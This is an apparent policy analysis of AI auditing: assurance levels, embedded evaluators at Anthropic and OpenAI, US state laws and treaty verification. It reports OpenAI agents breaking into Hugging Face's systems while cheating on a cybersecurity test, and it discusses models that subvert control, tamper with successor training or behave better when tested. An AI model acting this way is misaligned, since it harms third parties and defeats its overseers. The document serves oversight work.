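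Suppose an auditor certifies that a company's internal coding agents can't reach the open internet. The finding depends on a settings file that lists the sites the agents may contact. Every hour, the auditor's software computes a hash of that file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. When an engineer adds a site so that the agents can download software, the hash no longer matches, and a public register marks the finding as lapsed. The auditor, not the company, decides whether the change matters, and has ten working days to review it. If the agents can only download files from the new site, the auditor reissues the finding with the new settings. If they could also use the site to send messages out, the finding stays lapsed until the company fixes the problem.

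The finding should also lapse if the hashes stop arriving. Otherwise, the company could avoid a lapse by disconnecting the monitor.

Hourly checks work for settings, but they can't measure how seriously managers take safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, like that, and another review after any major event, such as a new release or a serious incident.

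A rule that is too sensitive would make certificates useless. Suppose a certificate for a whole company lapses if any of 20 independent conditions fails, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a given month. The chance that at least one fails in a month is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the certificate has only about a 13% chance of lasting two months. Readers would soon ignore the lapses. Tying each condition only to the findings that depend on it works better, because a new network setting then doesn't cancel a finding about how the board reviews incidents.

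### Testing before the model is finished

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not intended the attack, and outside researchers later investigated how it happened.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model's last checkpoint shortly before its public release. The attack came much earlier in development, so the damage was done before such a test would have begun.

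Apollo adds three more general reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, for example if the model starts a rogue deployment or tampers with the training of its successor. Much also depends on company procedures that a test of the model alone can't measure, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do after an alarm. Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual.

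The point about when evaluators need to be present is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish that their presence would have prevented the attack. An evaluator reading the previous week's logs would have learned about the break-in at Hugging Face only after it had happened. Preventing it would have required someone watching live who could stop the agents. AAL-3 includes live monitoring, but an auditor's job is to examine and report, so the company still needs staff who will act on a warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo also had an interest in the argument for embedded evaluation, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

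### Anthropic's three tiers

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence." But Reuters reports, citing two people with knowledge of the talks over terms, that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

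Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic is therefore giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and conclusions.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is at this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require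 redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Only METR has reached this tier so far.

METR's six-person team has company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

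Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The team's work is also kept separate, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see it. The concern about leaks is reasonable, but the architecture can matter for safety. For example, it can affect how much reasoning a model does without writing it down, and many monitors depend on reading what the model writes.

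Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR had already been working at Anthropic on another project, assessing how fast the company's AI research is speeding up. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." An outsider with only the public report could not have established that. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this project was separate from the embedded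 evaluation.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondhand summary of the same assessment, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusion, which makes METR's freedom to publish it less valuable.

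### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies how AI models work internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the announcement. OpenAI offers the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use," including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

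Apollo has published the most detail. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align or control it or its successors. It will assess four claims:

- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Demanding tests don't bring it out.
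- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, OpenAI would be able to tell.

The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, because a single attempt would make it false, even one that went undetected. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide only selected models and checkpoints, along with records of behavior that its monitors flagged. If Apollo finds no attempts, it can vouch only for the models and records it saw.

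Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

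METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the alignment work is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.

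According to Mother Jones, Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance. Goodfire will instead help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. This looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't give outsiders much independent assurance.

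Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) were among the signatories of the White House accord, NPR reported, but its pledge doesn't require them to give anyone the same access as an employee. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that much safety testing, including Google DeepMind's, was still done inside the companies.

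### How the arrangements compare with AAL-3

| AAL-3 requirement | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Several years | Not yet; announced in October 2026 | No; Apollo's pilot lasts four months |
| White-box access to all models | Partly; architecture is off limits | Partly; selected models and checkpoints |
| Authority to examine any decision | Partly; wide access with three excluded categories | No; approved staff and agreed topics |
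| Live monitoring of training and deployment | Partly at most; internal tools, but no promise to watch everything | Partly; Goodfire monitors training runs, mainly for OpenAI |
| Compute accounting | No; the team's task is to assess risk | No; the work covers alignment and safeguards |
| Payment from outside the company | Yes | Yes for METR; the other three would have to show it |
| Certificates that lapse | No; METR publishes assessments | No; the assessors publish reports |

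Only METR's arrangement clearly meets the requirement for outside payment, because METR takes no fee for its risk assessments. Neither arrangement clearly meets any of the other requirements. The missing compute accounting matters most for claims about a whole company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw data on the computing power used for training during its separate work at Anthropic, but seeing a company's figures does not account for all its chips.

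The table also doesn't show how deep the access goes. OpenAI's offer includes source code and records from its largest reinforcement learning run, so METR might learn more about that run than its Anthropic team learns about any one model. The Anthropic team has more freedom to follow a lead from one part of the company to another. That freedom matters more than depth if the worry is concealment, because a company that wanted to hide something would leave it out of the agreed scope.

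### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November terms don't match it. He thinks OpenAI chose four good assessors and is glad the company is doing this work voluntarily. But OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise, which looks to Mowshowitz like a retreat. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot leads to something better.

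The rules on talking to staff are the best test of the pledge. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, relaying NPR's reporting, says that assessors may have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list and must involve OpenAI's management before speaking with anyone else. They also can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing." Employees may not share a worry if management has to arrange the conversation. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, said the arrangement treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks.

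OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak with people who aren't on the list. OpenAI is right that no standard exists, and that would be a good defense if the dispute were about a fine point of access. But the terms fall short of any ordinary meaning of "employee-level" here, because OpenAI's own researchers presumably don't need management's help to talk to a colleague. METR had offered a workable definition in October, proposing that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. It also asked for private interviews with staff.

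Anthropic's terms come closer to that definition, though they aren't complete either.

### What six people can check

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argues that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave something unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive in the same article and hopes that access like this will become standard.

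A small team is likely to find common problems and likely to miss rare ones. Suppose each of six evaluators can carefully read five records a day for 200 days a year. If the company produces 200,000 relevant records a year, the team would read 6,000 of them, or 3%. A problem that affects one record in 100 would appear about 60 times in a random sample of that size, so the team would almost certainly notice it. If the evidence of a problem is in a single record, the team has only a 3% chance of reading it. The team can therefore learn a good deal about whether staff routinely follow a safety policy, but very little about whether anyone has ever broken it, which is the kind of question many AAL-3 claims address.

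AI could do some of the reading, though the investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests the current limits of this approach. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. An auditor who uses AI this way should have people recheck a random sample of what the AI dismissed, and report how often the AI was wrong.

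Specialists can also spread their effort over several companies. Apollo Research argues that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could, but that an outside group can build expertise in detecting subversion, Apollo's own field, and use it at every company. The companies' fear of leaks makes this harder. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion in the autumn would prevent evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If every company demanded that, the small pool of qualified people would have to split up, and nobody could compare companies at first hand.

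### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell uses the same comparison to criticize Anthropic, pointing out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them.

The examiners also have legal authority, whereas embedded evaluation is voluntary, so an AI company that dislikes what evaluators are finding can narrow their access or end the arrangement. Doing so would badly hurt the company's reputation, especially if the evaluators could explain publicly what had happened. That risk is probably enough to deter a company from shutting out evaluators over a mildly embarrassing report, but much less likely to deter one with something serious to hide, since the findings might hurt its reputation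 more than the refusal would.

Nuclear power is a closer model for employee-level access. US regulations require nuclear plants to give the government's resident inspectors office space and access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The plants pay fees to the regulator but don't choose the inspectors. The regulator rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the people they check. AAL-3 auditors could face the same problem, since an engagement of several years lets them learn how a company works but also form friendships there. An auditing firm could keep the contract while replacing some of its auditors every few years.

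Legal power and a large staff still don't guarantee that inspectors will catch problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made from its London office, although US regulators had dozens of examiners stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation later found that the bank had left data about the trades out of routine reports to its regulator. The examiners relied on what the bank chose to send them. An auditor working inside an AI company could end up in the same position, which is why AAL-3 requires that monitoring data reach the auditor without passing through the company first.

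International nuclear inspectors, who check whether governments are diverting material to weapons, rely more on visits, cameras and seals than on living at a plant. Governments can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency announced this, so other governments knew the inspections had become weaker. According to Mother Jones, many of OpenAI's agreements let it approve each member of the research team. If an AI company keeps that power, the evaluator should at least be free to publish how many people the company turned down.

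## Writing an assurance level into a law or contract

Suppose a law says only that every AI company must "obtain an independent audit of its safety practices each year." A company could comply by giving a small firm a few policy documents and three weeks of API access to one chatbot, then publishing a one-page summary. That is an AAL-1 audit at best. A rival that opened its records to a large team for six months would get no more credit. The clause doesn't even guarantee AAL-1, because it doesn't require the company to provide earlier checkpoints, chains of thought or a version without filters.

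The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even looser. NPR reported that its six signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator." Because of the "or," a company could keep the promise by hiring someone to run tests using only public information, which Brundage and colleagues wouldn't call an audit.

Writing "AAL-2" into a clause helps, but a court would struggle to apply a level that its designers call a preliminary sketch. A safer clause spells out the requirements, uses the level as a label, and states that the requirements prevail if the two conflict. A statute should also let an agency update the technical details, since a legislature may take years to amend them.

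### The drafting checklist

The right-hand column shows how a drafter might fill in each term for an AAL-2 audit. The numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Leading AI companies" | Any company that spent over $100 million on training in the past year, for all its models, including those it uses only internally |
| Standard | "Responsible practices" | The company's safety framework as of a stated date, plus minimum standards that the company didn't write |
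| Access | "Relevant information" | Checkpoints, chains of thought, versions without safeguards, full lists of test runs, and logs and interviewees of the auditor's choosing |
| Auditor | "Independent" | Stated qualifications, no shares in the company, a 12-month gap after working there, and a fee that doesn't depend on the findings |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | Every year, with at least four months of work |
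| Triggers for a new audit | "Material changes" | A more capable model, new tools, the loss of a safeguard or a serious incident; affected findings lapse until the auditor reviews them |
| Who reads the full report | "The company will publish a summary" | The regulator or customer gets the unredacted report within 30 days, and the public gets a redacted one with the auditor's comments on the redactions |
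| What follows a bad finding | "The company will respond" | The company fixes the problem by a set date and can't release the model until the auditor has checked the fix |

Deciding which companies to cover is hard. Illinois uses revenue, which misses a well-funded company that builds a dangerous model before it earns much. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), instead proposes covering any company that has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and has trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 calculations. ARI acknowledges that companies will learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, so it wants the regulator to revisit the threshold on a fixed schedule.

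The standard a company is audited against deserves the most care. ARI distinguishes *compliance*, whether a company follows its own safety framework, from *adequacy*, whether that framework is good enough. A company whose framework promises very little can pass a compliance audit at any assurance level.

A law can also impose consequences without setting a standard. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, criticized federal vetting of new models for this in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission for a broad release, so permission would always be refused. That prediction was too strong, since OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra that September. But ARI, which wants much more regulation than the White House does, also objects that the administration is blocking releases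 on unspecified criteria.

Emma Hatheway (2026) criticizes the opposite arrangement in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that reviewing a model without any consequence isn't meaningful oversight. That goes a little far, since a published finding can still warn customers, but a review that is secret and has no consequences protects nobody.

### Existing laws against the checklist

| Instrument | Who is covered | Is an outside audit mandatory? | Standard | Consequence of a breach |
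|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year from 2028 | The company's own safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No | The company's own safety framework | Civil penalty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors | No | Standards that a state agency will identify | Auditors can lose official recognition |
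| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No | The company's own safety framework | Civil penalty |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Not under the Act; the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Duties in the Act, and the company's framework under the code | Fines under the Act |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Promised, but "auditor or evaluator" | The company's safety practices | None in law |

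Illinois is the only state that makes AI companies hire an auditor. The requirement comes from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification, because earlier laws mostly had companies assess and report on themselves.

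According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the Illinois auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework and can't have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, the public, the state's emergency agency, and the Attorney General get a summary and a redacted report.

The Illinois audit checks whether the company did what it said it would do, which is an AAL-2 question, but the result may not justify AAL-2 confidence. Although LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access among the subjects the act regulates, access to documents supports much weaker conclusions than the right to rerun tests and choose whom to interview. The company and its auditor should therefore put the AAL-2 access list in their contract. Because the developer hires and presumably pays the auditor, the audit would also fall short of AAL-3 unless the money came from elsewhere.

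The penalties are small. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the estimated cost of a single AAL-2 audit. The $3 million maximum for later violations is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a far smaller share for the largest. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fines.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system for recognizing expert auditors as "independent verification organizations." The law doesn't require any developer to hire one, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the results. The state can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. The law doesn't set a minimum level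 of access for verifiers.

AB 1405, signed the same day, will allow only registered auditors to sell or carry out a "covered" audit in California from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these auditors can't assess their own earlier work, or assign an audit to anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

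A covered audit is an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that tests a model for dangerous abilities, or an embedded team that publishes its own view of the risks, might fall outside that definition and so not have to register. A drafter who wants California's independence rules to apply to such work should say so in the contract.

The two states' laws could complement each other, because Illinois requires audits and California has more detailed rules for auditors. Newsom ordered his officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. That is eight months before the Illinois audits begin, so an Illinois company could choose an auditor that meets California's criteria.

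New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows the same model as SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template emerging among the three states, which makes other states more likely to copy Illinois's audit clause, along with any weaknesses in it.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, but they can do this themselves. The voluntary code of practice also calls for qualified outside evaluators. It exempts models that are at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, and companies that have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Few evaluators are available, so companies may be able to use the second exception often. A tighter clause would require the regulator to confirm that no qualified evaluator was available.

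### California's November recommendations

Newsom's September order also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists two ideas relevant to assurance. One is to place a verifier on site at each frontier company. The other is to check the safety documents that companies file against standards that a verifier considers adequate. The second idea is weak if companies choose their verifiers and verifiers choose the standard, because a company can then look for the easiest standard.

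The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, avoids that problem by having the state set baseline standards. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts, had earlier helped propose licensing private regulators.

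UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed verifiers would make ongoing assessments, have "sufficient access" to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Giving regulators the unredacted findings is clearly better than only publishing a redacted report. But "sufficient" and "ongoing" could describe either an on-site team or a few weeks of API tests before each release, so a bill would need to define both terms.

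The experts also want the state to consider assigning auditors itself, much as Gujarat did for its factories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports another proposal, to fund a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The surcharge would make deeper audits less attractive. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a company would pay an extra $30,000 on a $300,000 AAL-1 audit and an extra $100,000 on a $1 million AAL-2 audit. A charge based on the company's size would raise money without making deeper audits more expensive.

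Officials could order the company to shut down a model at once if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The company could then challenge the order in court. None of this is binding without legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

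*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from the same month, is more cautious. Carnegie (2026) defends the basic approach of SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives government ways to verify it. Acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed, so the law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Carnegie still wants California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, and considers the amount of detail in companies' frameworks one of the most important early choices. This matters even more in Illinois, where a vague framework would leave the auditor with little to check.

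### Federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Its outside evaluations of safety frameworks could go beyond the Illinois audit if the evaluators judge whether a framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has called for a committee vote.

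Passing any strong bill will be difficult. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

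ARI would begin with government examiners because it thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Its plan has three phases:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. For each type of risk, the government and a private verifier both examine the company, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two private verifiers examine the company. The company chooses one and the government assigns the other.

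The government would move to the next phase only for types of risk where enough accredited verifiers existed. It would always do some examinations itself and keep the final say on whether frameworks are adequate. Companies would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its income from one company.

In the second phase, two teams would independently examine the same company for the same risk, and a marked disagreement would trigger a review. The regulator could also compare the teams' findings to begin measuring detection rates.

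One objection is that the federal government isn't ready. At the January estimate, AAL-2 audits of six companies would cost at least $6 million of its testing center's $10 million annual budget, and AAL-3 audits of all six would exceed that budget. The Associated Press reports that the center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. These problems are mainly a reason to provide the dedicated funding and special hiring powers in ARI's plan before the duty to examine begins.

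### Contracts and insurance

A large customer can require an audit without a new law. The US Defense Department does something similar for its suppliers' cybersecurity. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a contract states which of three grades a supplier must reach. Suppliers assess themselves for the lowest grade, many need an accredited outside assessor for the middle one, and government assessors check the highest. A supplier that lies about its grade can face penalties for defrauding the government.

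The program covers how suppliers protect sensitive information rather than whether an AI model is dangerous, but the same method would work for AALs. A buyer could name the level in the contract, make a valid audit a condition of payment, and reserve the right to cancel if the finding lapses. The main limit is the buyer's bargaining power. A single hospital can't make a frontier AI company open its training logs, but a national health service or a group of large customers using the same clause might.

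Buyers of ordinary AI products have more auditors to choose from. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in 2025 by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under a previous government, counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which it valued at about £1 billion in 2024. It projected that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. But independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market, and checking a company's hiring software is very different from auditing a frontier developer.

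Insurers can make an audit a condition of cover. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against a standard called AIUC-1. These audits cover the products that businesses build and use, not the development of frontier models.

A 2022 cyber insurance case shows why an insurer might want more than the client's word. The insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy after a client suffered a ransomware attack, saying the client had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to void the policy. An audit beforehand could have exposed the gap in time to fix it. Canceling a policy after a loss also hurts anyone counting on it for compensation, so a policy that depends on an audit should state what happens to existing claims when a finding lapses.

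### Legal protection in return for an audit

A thorough audit produces a written record of a company's weaknesses. If one of them later causes harm, the injured person's lawyers may be able to use the report in court, which gives companies a reason not to commission one. Supporters of legal protection argue that the law should correct this incentive, and that protection would also create steady demand for auditors.

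Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved organization had certified its model, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An injured person could still have won, but only by overcoming that presumption. Legislators removed this protection. Under the final law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

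ARI opposes any immunity, safe harbor or presumption for developers. The strongest reason is that the legal protection could be far larger than the reduction in risk. A clean report from a shallow audit may lower the chance of a serious problem only slightly, but the developer could still receive a presumption of reasonable care. That presumption would also give companies another reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

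California's final wording is the better compromise. A court can give a lot of weight to a recent AAL-2 audit of the system that caused the harm, and almost none to an AAL-1 test of an older version with different tools. If a legislature wants to offer more protection, it could limit that protection to the risks and versions the auditor examined, require at least AAL-2, and withdraw the protection from any company that misled its auditor. Without that last condition, the law would protect companies that deceived their auditors.

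### When the rule becomes a checklist

A precise rule is easier to enforce, but also easier to satisfy without improving anything. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Auditors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about companies that test their models for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

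Both are probably right, but about different parts of the rule. Fixed requirements work well for access, independence and reporting, which don't depend much on the latest model, but badly for the tests themselves. If a law named ten tests in 2027, developers could train their models to pass them, and by 2029 the models might recognize all ten. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts don't agree on which risks matter most.

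ARI would have the regulator update the standards regularly without lowering the public's margin of safety. This would stop companies from weakening their commitments whenever a competitor pulled ahead. It could also make an outdated test hard to drop, because someone would have to show that its replacement was at least as protective.

A drafter can leave room for judgment inside a fixed rule. For example, a contract could reserve a quarter of the auditor's time for problems that aren't on any list and require a separate opinion on whether the company's framework is adequate. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the work, which would make it harder for an auditor to do only the minimum.

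## Setting the terms of an international agreement

Courts can order a company to open its records to an auditor but cannot compel the United States or China to do so. Each government therefore has to decide for itself what evidence would convince it that the other is keeping a promise. Negotiators can still follow the same steps as someone drafting a contract, first stating the promise, then deciding what would count as a breach, and then choosing the assurance level.

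### Five possible promises

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Level that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed amount of computing power | Chips whose work nobody can account for, or a model too capable for the computing power declared | AAL-3 among allies, AAL-4 between rivals |
| Tests before every release | A release that came before its test results, or scores an auditor can't reproduce | AAL-2 for public releases, AAL-4 if the promise covers secret models |
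| Secure storage of model weights | Copies on unlisted machines, or an authorized break-in that succeeds | AAL-3 |
| No use of AI for stated purposes, such as designing biological weapons | Records of the forbidden use, or a model retrained for it | AAL-4 for large operations, no level for small ones |
| Prompt notice of serious incidents | An incident in a company's log, or one a victim reports, that nobody passed on | AAL-2, or AAL-3 if the company may hide incidents |

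Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for agreements between rivals but don't assign levels to particular promises. The levels in the table are inferences from what each level should detect and how much a government would gain by cheating.

A government would gain most from cheating on a cap on training compute. Secretly training a much more capable model could win it a military or economic lead, and it could order the company to help hide the training run. A promise to test before release is easier to check because the release is public, so the other side can note the date and ask for the results. If the promise also covers models that a company or an army uses internally, inspectors have no public release to start from and face nearly the same problem as with the cap.

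Governments have less reason to cheat on weight security, since each already wants to protect its own models from theft. But an inspector who finds a hole in the defenses also learns a way to break in, so rivals might accept only an auditor from a neutral country who reports just a pass or a fail. A promise to secure weights also conflicts with publishing them for anyone to download. China's president, Xi Jinping, has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An agreement would therefore have to state which models the security rules cover.

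States can easily sign limits on how AI is used, but checking compliance is hard. *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (ChannelNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council in September that states start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and also build systems to verify commitments. But a small group asking a model about pathogens needs far fewer chips than a company training a model, so inspectors who watch large data centers could easily miss it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it.

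Some incidents can be discovered because the victim is in another country. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign government's website leaves traces there, and investigators can compare the date of the break-in with the date of the notice. An incident contained inside a company's own systems would appear only in the company's records.

Assurance levels grade audits of companies, but a treaty binds states, and a state can run its own AI project in a military laboratory that no company audit covers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers mostly at RAND, a policy research organization, divides the problem into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that the models have the required properties, that known data centers have no unexplained activity, and that nobody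 has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. AAL-4 audits of every known company could address the first three, but the fourth would require inspectors to search a whole country.

### What the lower levels can support

Governments can learn from each other without AAL-4 by exchanging test methods, publishing results in a common format, and running the same test on the same model to see if their scores agree. An open-weight model would suit the shared test well because neither side would have to reveal anything secret.

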